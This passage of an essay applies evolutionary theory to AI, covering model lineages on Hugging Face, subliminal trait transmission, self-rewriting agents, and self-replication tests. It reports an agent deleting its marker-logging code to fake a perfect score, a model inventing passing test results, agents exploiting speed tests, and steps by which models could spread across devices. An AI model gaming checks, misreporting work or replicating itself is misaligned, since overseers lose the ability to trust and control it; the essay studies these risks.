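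Viruses nevertheless change over time because people rewrite them, as people did with photocopied chain letters. An author can alter an existing virus to avoid detection and release the new version. Some viruses also vary their appearance from copy to copy, but they do so using a method that an author wrote. Antivirus software and security updates then affect which versions spread. Lewontin's conditions can therefore hold for a family of viruses even if a virus left alone hardly evolves.

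A computer virus copies itself, but its author supplies the variation and usually the purpose. Even so, the virus can keep spreading after its author wants it to stop. A language model able to copy itself and revise its own code could also supply the variation.

Ray kept Tierra on a simulated computer, so its programs were only data on the real one. He did this partly to guard against evolving viruses, since programs that evolved in real machine code might be hard to eradicate as their code kept changing.

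### From closed worlds to open ones

Simulated worlds are good for finding out what copying, variation and selection can produce. Tierra's parasites show that exploitation can evolve without anyone designing it. Researchers can also record every ancestor, which would let them calculate both terms of the Price equation exactly. They can do experiments that would be impossible with living things. In *Digital Evolution*, Richard Lenski describes testing each mutation before it occurs in a population, then allowing or blocking it according to its effect on fitness.

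The results are much less useful for predicting how likely evolution is elsewhere, because they depend on how the researchers built each world. When Ray compared several machine languages for Tierra, the best run in the original language shortened the starting program to 30% of its length, but the best run in the second only reached 57%. Runs in another language, SUBLEQ, produced no self-copiers. Ray also had to make his language tolerate random changes and add errors before anything could evolve, and nobody has set up the internet to support evolution.

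*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that programs in these simulated worlds copy only a description of themselves, while the world's rules provide the machinery that produces the copy. Outside a simulation, a program needs computers and electricity to spread, and it must either obtain them itself or have an owner who provides them.

The simulations may also underestimate how far programs could evolve in an open world. Cicala and colleagues' programs had only 32 bytes, which limited how complex they could become, and their tasks were all of one kind. Ray hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animals that he dated to about 600 million years ago, but he acknowledged that Tierra fell far short. A larger and more varied environment might let programs develop further, particularly if their changes were better than random.

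Outside a simulation, people can also adapt their response to self-copying programs. Tierra's reaper followed the same rules however the programs changed, whereas a security team that discovers a new virus can update its defences and remove the copies it finds. The line ends if the team finds every copy, but if it misses those that are hardest to detect, it selects for concealment.

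## Families of openly released AI models

Hugging Face is a public website where anyone can download an AI model, modify it and publish the result. It hosted 2.67 million public models on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Typically a company releases a base model and other people adapt it for their own purposes. Many of them name the model they started from, so researchers can follow these lines of descent directly. Bennett and colleagues had to infer the descent of chain letters from their similarities.

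### Family trees built from labels

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models and linked them using the tags that identify a model's parent. One family, which starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 147 members over five generations. IBM's model had 18 children, but only two of those had children. In other families, some lines ran to nearly 40 generations.

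Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the text of the models' records, which list details such as task, languages and licence. Records from the same family were more alike than those of models picked at random, and records of close relatives were generally more alike than those of distant ones. This satisfies Godfrey-Smith's version of the heredity condition, but only for the models' descriptions, since the researchers didn't compare weights or behaviour.

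Two models with the same parent were on average more alike than either was to the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite. Suppose that each child independently changes a given trait with probability $m$, so that it matches its parent with probability $1-m$. If every change produces a different value, two siblings match only when neither has changed, which has the lower probability $(1-m)^2$. But if every change leads to the same new value, they also match when both have changed, and the probability becomes

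$$(1-m)^2+m^2$$

This is higher than $1-m$ when $m$ is more than one half. So for at least some traits in some families, most children must have changed in the same way. The tags may account for part of this, because siblings' tags all include the same parent's name and the parent's own tags don't.

The trees are only as accurate as the labels they are built from. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one missing or incorrect entry in an important field. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) cites research showing that a very large share of models descend from a few base designs, without consistent records of which model came from which. Companies also release several sizes of the same model as separate starting points, which the trees treat as unrelated.

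### Changes in one direction

Across the whole site, most changes from parent to child went in consistent directions. In 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the two models had different licences, and the child's was usually more permissive. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models forbids some uses, such as making pornography, and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement. Developers of modified versions who changed the licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which forbids particular uses. Child models also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift towards English. Their documentation, called a model card, was about half as long on average, and in about 30% of child models it included wording that suggested software had written it.

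Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. But a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, not to selection. Testing for selection would require separately measuring whether models with permissive licences or short cards had more children. Some changes may be only in the labels. A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text may list only English, even if the model still works in other languages.

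Selection may favor longer documentation, even though developers shorten it when they adapt a model. Wu and colleagues compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the least popular 80%, and found that the popular ones had longer model cards and more code examples, so users seem to prefer models with more documentation. In Nettle's third simulation, pupils likewise simplified the complicated songs that had attracted them. The comparison is loose, since popular models often come from large companies that can afford to write good documentation, and a popular model needn't have many descendants.

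Licences show a similar mismatch. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion model downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. People who adapted models tended to relax the licence terms, yet the share of downloads going to models with open-use licences was about a tenth lower in 2025 than before.

### Four ways to inherit

The simplest form of inheritance is an exact copy of a model's weights. Many published copies are quantized, with each weight rounded to fewer digits to save memory. Thirteen of Granite's 18 children were quantized versions. People rarely develop quantized models further, so a quantized model may have many downloads but very low fitness.

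Fine-tuning can change all the inherited weights, but to save memory developers often leave them alone and train a small add-on called an adapter. In a widely used method, LoRA, the adapter for a table of weights $W_0$ consists of two narrow tables, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to the original:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$, the rank, is the width of the narrow tables, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The child therefore consists of an unaltered copy of its parent and a small adapter that encodes the differences.

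Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Laufer and colleagues compare this to sexual reproduction. They left merged models out of their measurements of resemblance because a tree allows each model only one parent. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of popular models, merged models received only 3.8% of downloads in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025.

A model can also learn from another model's outputs, a process called distillation. The "student" copies none of the "teacher's" weights. It works like a guest who tastes a cake and tries to bake it at home. Hugging Face's family tags don't cover this kind of descent. Experiments since 2025 have found that a student can pick up more than the outputs visibly contain.

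### An owl in the numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but it became much more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the effect depended on the teacher and student coming from the same base model. For example, the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

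Cloud and colleagues explained the condition by the shared starting weights. In the simplest case, suppose that training has shifted the teacher's weights from the common starting point by a small amount $d$. Let $J$ describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $Jd$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

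$$d\cdot(\eta J^{\top}Jd)=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

Imitating the teacher on any data, including numbers, can therefore move the student in the teacher's direction but not in the opposite one. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer applies. The argument fits the owl experiment only loosely, because the instruction to love owls didn't change the teacher's weights.

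In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition on small models whose histories they knew. They fine-tuned teacher models to have a preference, trained student models on numbers the teachers generated, and compared these students with controls that had learned from teachers without the preference.

| Shared by teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in the preference in those runs (percentage points) |
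|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights but not order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect can therefore occur without a common origin, but it is then far weaker. The numbers were also more closely related to the preference than they looked. When Tang and colleagues replaced them with random numbers that occurred just as often, students from one family of models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while those from another acquired only 5% to 36%.

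Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no effect in Llama 3.1. In Qwen, it usually faded if the standing instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. The effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate rank and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the finding about rank, because the best size of training step depends on the rank. When they adjusted the step size for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning needed far more data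 to have an effect.

That looks like the better explanation, since Tang and colleagues also found transmission without adapters. It means that a popular way of adapting models, which takes little compute, passes on hidden traits especially well.

Dubiński and colleagues transmitted traits more consequential than a preference for an animal. After a student learned from a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions, its own accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student with a different base model from the teacher's didn't improve. Other students learned from number sequences to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. They did so 23.5% of the time, and never when the prompt contained a male name or no name. A third group cheated at computer chess in 58.3% of games after training, up from 10.9% before. In the French and chess experiments, students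 mostly learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next numbers, which contain more information than the numbers themselves. Students in the French experiment needed 50 times as much data when they were trained on the numbers alone.

Training a model on the outputs of a closely related model may pass on a trait that no inspection of the data would reveal. Using outputs from a model from another family reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

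### Popular models and better ones

Users do not reliably find the best models. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) evaluated more than 2,000 models from four families and found rarely downloaded models in every family that did better than the popular ones. One descendant of Llama 3.1 8B solved 96.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% for the popular version, and cost no more to run. In the Mistral 7B family, the corresponding scores were 80.7% and 40.6%.

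Picking the best-scoring model from hundreds somewhat exaggerates its lead, and some developers may have trained their models on problems similar to those in the tests, but differences this large are hard to dismiss. More than 90% of the overlooked models had no documentation of the relevant strength, and most users chose an official release. In the family built on Qwen 3B, two official versions received over 80% of the downloads. However, Kahana and colleagues compared models only with others in the same family, so quality may matter more when people choose between families.

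Model families replace one another. According to Longpre and colleagues, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025. Models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, received 14% of downloads in the most recent year.

The computing resources needed to run a model affect which versions spread within a family. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, presumably because most users can't run the largest models. In the sample of popular models, quantized versions grew from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that specialise in repackaging other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, so their choices influence which models ordinary users can run.

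Hugging Face users can show approval of a model by "liking" it, but Wu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 between the rankings by likes and by downloads. Software makes many downloads automatically, without anyone choosing the model. For example, a program called vLLM fetches an old model, OPT-125M, for its own testing. Such automation makes it hard to say how concentrated downloads are. Kahana and colleagues estimate that 0.0015% of models, or about 30 out of two million, receive 95% of downloads. But Longpre and colleagues, who counted at most one download per user per day over five years, found that 2,875 popular models accounted for only half of downloads.

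None of these figures measures fitness directly. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model detects explicit images, but the model with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, which generates images. The data also include each model's traits and declared children, so someone could calculate the covariance in the Price equation for licences, languages or size. This would test selection much better than counting downloads.

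### Who chooses the parents

In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel argues that natural selection is already shaping AI because models meet Lewontin's three conditions: they vary, modified versions resemble their parents, and developers copy some more than others. Traits and patterns of weights can also spread, so the copied unit need not be a whole model. Models can evolve even though they depend on people to copy them, just as viruses depend on cells and still evolve quickly.

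The conditions seem to hold, at least roughly, but the comparison with viruses answers only the objection about dependence. A cell doesn't choose which virus to copy, whereas somebody chose the parent of every fine-tuned model on Hugging Face, paid for the training and decided to publish the result. By bturtel's own account, developers select models for their size, speed and test scores, which is breeder selection.

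These breeders are unusual because they are so numerous and have no common plan. Nobody decided that modified models should have shorter documentation or looser licences. But each developer can examine a model and reject it, so "natural selection" is a misleading name for selection on traits that developers check.

The analogy with evolution fits better for traits that nobody checks. Developers who choose a base model for its mathematics also copy its other habits, just as programmers copied security flaws along with useful files. A hidden preference could spread through a large family this way without helping anyone or making the model more popular. Natural selection would favour such a trait only if it caused more copies to be made, and none of these studies has found a trait that does this unnoticed.

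If developers discovered a harmful trait in a base model, they could stop using it, and Hugging Face could remove it from the site, but neither could recall copies that people had already downloaded. To find the model's published descendants, they would have to rely on family tags, which are often missing or wrong and don't record which models were trained on its outputs.

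## AI agents that rewrite themselves

People choose which models on Hugging Face to adapt and what to change in them. Since 2025, several research groups have given part of this work to AI agents that rewrite their own programs. An agent is a language model combined with ordinary software, often called a harness, that lets the model run commands, edit files and keep track of its work. Rewriting the harness takes far less computing power than training a new model, and it can greatly change what the same model achieves.

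The main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025). The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so Zhang and colleagues test each new version instead. They keep an archive of earlier versions, an idea they take from Darwinian evolution.

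### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The archive starts with a single coding agent. In the main experiment, the agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The editing tool can change a file only by replacing all of it.

A cycle begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. If an agent solves a share $a$ of its test tasks and already has $n$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

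$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(a-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours those with few children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, if neither has children yet. Once the better agent has nine working children and the other still has none, their chances are about equal. Every agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent unless its score is perfect.

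OpenAI's model o1 then reads the parent's record of a task it failed, including the test its solution didn't pass, and proposes one general improvement. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, and the result is the child. This is guided variation in a strong sense, because each change responds to a particular failure.

Zhang and colleagues then tested each child on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, or, in separate runs, on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, each child first tried ten tasks to check that it could still edit code, then another 50 if it could. The most promising agents tried 140 more.

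Finally, the system adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discarded about half the children in the SWE-bench run because they failed this check. In evolutionary terms they were sterile, because an agent that can't edit code can't produce a modified copy of itself.

After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On the full Polyglot test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench agents had learned to view selected lines of a file and replace single passages. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. Two of the winning agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, much as a harmful mutation came just before the EQU function appeared in Avida.

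These are 2025 scores from models that their developers have since replaced, and the SWE-bench Verified test is flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of coding ability. Comparisons between agents that run on the same model are more reliable, because the flaws affect those agents in much the same way.

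The improvements didn't always carry over to other models. The best SWE-bench agent did even better with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of the tasks with the evolved harness and 19.0% with the original one. But the best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Gains of about one percentage point are too small to be evidence that the improvements are general, though Zhang and colleagues count them as such. The Polyglot run may mostly have fixed difficulties that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't.

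### What selection added

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from those on the full test.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
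| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive did the most damage. The system then replaced each working agent with its first working successor, whatever the successor's score, so good agents left no more descendants than bad ones. This is close to the transmission chains in which language models passed on stories, except that the system also discarded broken versions. A capable model still proposed changes after reading about specific failures, but together these changes produced almost no overall improvement. Some of them surely helped, but without an archive the system couldn't return to an earlier agent after a bad change.

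In the version where the starting agent wrote every change, the archive and tests were the same as before, but that agent never improved. This version still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Self-modification accounts for the other 11. Improved agents also produced working children more often, in 51.3% of cases compared with 32.5% for the starting agent. The design depends on agents that get better at coding tasks also getting better at rewriting themselves, and this result supports that assumption.

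The size of these differences is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point gap on that benchmark is probably not due to chance. The SWE-bench comparison seems to rest on one expensive run of each version.

Always choosing the best agent as the parent also lowered the SWE-bench score by about ten points. The MATLAB contestants also tended to copy the leader, which made their programs more alike. An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that addresses this problem. It guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, much as dairy farmers judge a bull by his daughters' milk.

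The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites only part of itself. Its agents could change their tools, instructions and working methods, but not the weights of the underlying model, the tests, the rule for choosing parents or the conditions for entering the archive. Zhang and colleagues set the breeding goal in advance, and a program applied it. They suggest that future versions might retrain the model or revise the search procedure.

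### An agent that hid the problem

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary command and result instead of running anything. In one case, its output showed that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers in its log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. An agent earned one point for avoiding such imitations and, if it did, a second point for using tools in every call to the model.

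Over 150 cycles, one agent reached 1.67 by making real improvements, such as removing invented tool results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The detector then had nothing to find, even if the model still invented results.

The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents during self-modification, and found that this kind of cheating happened more often when the code was visible. Hiding the test reduces cheating but can't eliminate it, because a change that happens to disable a test gets the same reward as one that solves the task. Searching harder doesn't help either. Lo and Zhao (2026) prove for a simple model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that more search with a wrong target only speeds up progress towards the wrong behaviour. People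 discovered the deception here by reading the record of exactly what the agent had changed.

### AlphaEvolve and AIDE²

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also combines a language model with selection. The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluation scores the results, and the system builds on the successful ones, much like the search in the Core War experiment. AlphaEvolve evolves a program for a given problem but doesn't rewrite itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places it among systems whose search procedure people still largely design by hand.

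The distinction is less sharp in practice, because AI systems run on programs too. Srikanth and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as an example of using AI to write kernels, the low-level routines that do the calculations on AI chips. A faster kernel could make the next model cheaper to train, even though AlphaEvolve itself stays the same.

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI built AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent. The research agent receives a program and a measurable goal, such as making a model's predictions more accurate. It writes one solution after another until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then submits one. A second agent, in an outer loop, rewrites the first agent's code and tests whether the new version submits better solutions for the same money.

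The research agent sees only a public score for each solution. The outer loop ranks agents by private scores, computed on data the research agent never sees, so an agent that only fits its solutions to the public data should do badly. Each rewrite starts from the best agent so far. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, this rule did worse than choosing parents more broadly. But the outer agent here can read all the earlier versions and their grades, so it can reuse ideas from versions it didn't keep.

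In an eight-day run, AIDE² made 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores are noisy. Suppose that all 100 agents, including the original, were equally good and their scores differed only by luck. The $k$-th agent would then have a chance of $1/k$ of getting the highest score so far, and the expected number of new records after the first agent would be

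$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{100}\approx 4.2$$

Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3. Some rewrites didn't work and received no score, which would lower the expected number slightly, but a count of records can't show that the agents improved.

Srikanth and colleagues have better evidence from four benchmarks that were not used for selection. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four. One task, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike any of the selection tasks. AIDE₈₅ and an earlier version, AIDE₄₇, found nearly the same improvement in all three of their runs, while the starting agent and the engineers' agent found a comparable one in at most one run each. AIDE₄₇ did better than AIDE₈₅ on two of the benchmarks, so later versions were not better at everything.

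The rewrites also changed how the research agent searches. The original always worked on its highest-scoring solution, while AIDE₈₅ develops several lines of solutions in parallel using different strategies, and every five steps it tries a new strategy on the best solution. AIDE₈₅ also no longer gives the model the full history of earlier attempts, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more money for further attempts.

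Some of the agent's code has no apparent benefit. One rule was supposed to stop the agent from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the test runs, they found that the rule had never changed which solution the agent submitted. The rule had spread because it was part of an agent that was better for other reasons. The researchers say it is unclear which parts of the agent matter and which are leftovers from earlier rewrites. Guided variation, like random mutation, can evidently leave useless code behind.

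AIDE₈₅ cheated less than its ancestor. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up kernels, then checked whether the gains held when the kernels were used to train a real model. The ancestor had exploited the speed test in 21 of 38 cases (55%), AIDE₈₅ in 12 of 38 (32%), and the engineers' agent in 39%. With so few cases, the difference between AIDE₈₅ and the engineers' agent could easily be chance, but the drop from its ancestor is larger. Nobody had selected for honesty on this task, but selection on private scores may have favoured it indirectly, since tricks that raise only the public score don't help an agent survive.

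In the main run, the outer agent was always the engineers' agent, although the paper's title uses the term "recursive self-improvement". The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the research agents ran on a different model, Gemini 3 Flash. This arrangement resembles the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the starting agent made all the changes. Srikanth and colleagues separately tested whether an improved agent is also a better improver by putting AIDE₄₇ in charge of the outer loop. Over three runs of 50 steps, it reached an average score of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the engineers' agent. It seemed to reach that score sooner, but the researchers call the result inconclusive. AIDE² therefore shows that an agent can improve another agent's program, but the evidence that improved agents are also better improvers comes mainly from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

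### How much AI companies leave to AI

These experiments keep the underlying models fixed. At companies that train new models, AI now does a large part of the work, though people still direct it. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of Claude's part in its AI research and development, using a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

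Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

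The 26% is a share of work, not of progress. Claude might lead many routine tasks while people make the few decisions that determine how good the next model is, or a few of its contributions might matter more than all the rest. The figure also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

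In a newer investigation, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

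The two findings may both be right because they measure different things. Anthropic compared its pace with the pace it would have without AI, while METR compared it with Anthropic's earlier pace. If AI caused between half and all of the extra 0.9, its added help since October 2025 made progress 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This range excludes any help AI was already giving before then. METR also included unreleased models, some of which finished training after Anthropic's August report.

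Employees' impressions are much less reliable. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. If that were accurate, the effect on the models should be larger, unless something else was holding progress back. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

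Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR had unusually deep access, but some information still wasn't made public. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

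### Who writes the changes and who chooses

AI supplies much of the variation in all these cases, but the division of labour differs.

| Case | What changes from one version to the next | Who writes the changes | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's program | The parent agent, from o1's suggestion | A fixed rule based on test scores and number of children |
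| AlphaEvolve | A program for a given problem | A language model | An automatic evaluation |
| AIDE² | The research agent's program | A separate agent | The highest private score |
| Anthropic's models | Code, data, training methods and weights | Employees and Claude | Employees, using results that Claude helps to produce |

All four are breeder selection, because people set the goal and can stop the process, but in the three experimental systems nobody inspects a version before it becomes a parent. A pigeon breeder who picks birds for their feathers will still notice if one is ill, whereas an automatic rule selects on the score alone. A breeder who didn't read the code would have thought the agent that deleted its markers was the best of its generation.

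People at Anthropic can read the code, but there is far too much of it to read closely. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to Mint, and Claude wrote most of the code the company adopted. Automatic monitors checked the agents' actions and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people.

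Much of the selection also happens before employees see a result, because an agent that leads a task can test several changes and submit only the best, as the MATLAB contestants could. Anthropic's index measures how much of the work Claude leads but not how many alternatives Claude rejects, so we can't use it to determine how much of the selection Claude already does.

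## Language models that reproduce

Anthropic's employees decide when to train another version of Claude, and the company pays for the computers. A model that could copy itself onto other machines would not have to wait for the employees' decision or the company's money. The simplest way is to duplicate the file that holds the model's weights and run the duplicate. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) credits Pan and colleagues with showing that AI agents can do this, in their 2024 paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. But the copy also needs a computer powerful enough to run it, and it has to keep running after the computer's owner notices, both of which are harder than duplicating a file.

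### From copying a file to spreading

RepliBench (2025) is a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI system would need to spread by itself. The system would have to obtain its own weights, gain access to computers, install itself on them and stay there. The tests come from the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

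Those models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. A model can also have a high average success rate across the steps and still be unlikely to complete them all. If it succeeded at each of four steps 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all four 13% of the time. The chance that both the model and its copy would do so is about 2%. A model can retry a failed step, but outside a test a failure may alert somebody. The UK AI Security Institute thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of any trying to replicate spontaneously. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, so current ones are probably more capable.

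On 12 October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models with openly available weights might soon spread across poorly secured household devices without using a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the experiments. In one, a model with 26 billion weights ran on 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. In another, a much larger model called GLM-5.2 had to install a working model on each of eight simulated devices, in a simplified network with some of the usual security removed. It succeeded on all eight in four of five trials, and on seven in the other.

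GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. GLM-5.2 itself has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, which was far too much for the devices. This wasn't self-replication in the sense of a system producing a working copy of itself. In that respect GLM-5.2 resembled a RepStrap, which can print parts for another kind of printer but not for itself. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, no other open-weight model completed the test.

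The only open model that could do the whole job was too big for the devices, and models small enough to fit could do many of the steps but not reliably all of them. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's estimate that small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. No small model has yet completed even the simplified test.

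Some experts doubt the warning, arguing that models are too big to move around efficiently and couldn't get enough computing power to operate independently, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. Some accused the company of "vendor exaggeration", and Anthropic does sell closed models that compete with open ones. Anthropic's own results show that the sceptics are right about size for now. A shortage of insecure devices seems a less likely obstacle, since an ordinary botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Kimwolf had taken over more than 1.8 million Android devices by 2025, according to Cybernews.

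Such a model could spread even if it copied itself slowly. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects a model on cheap hardware to take days over parts of the process, but says the network could still grow if each infected device led to enough others. Growth depends on how many working copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. If a copy takes five days to make and defenders remove each one after ten days, every copy leaves two more and the population grows, but if they remove each one after four days, the population dies out. A model that needs 15 television boxes also has to take over another 15 for every copy.

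### What exact copying rules out

Hintze argues that a model that makes perfect copies of its weight file replicates but can't evolve, because the copies are identical and selection requires differences between them. A population of such copies could become very large without evolving.

That is true of the copies of a single model. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic considers a mixed swarm of models a more realistic worst case. If several different models were spreading, some would leave more copies than others, and selection would act on those differences even if every copy were exact, as it did with versions A and B. But with exact copying, selection could only choose among the models that were there at the start, and nothing new would appear once the best spreader had displaced the rest.

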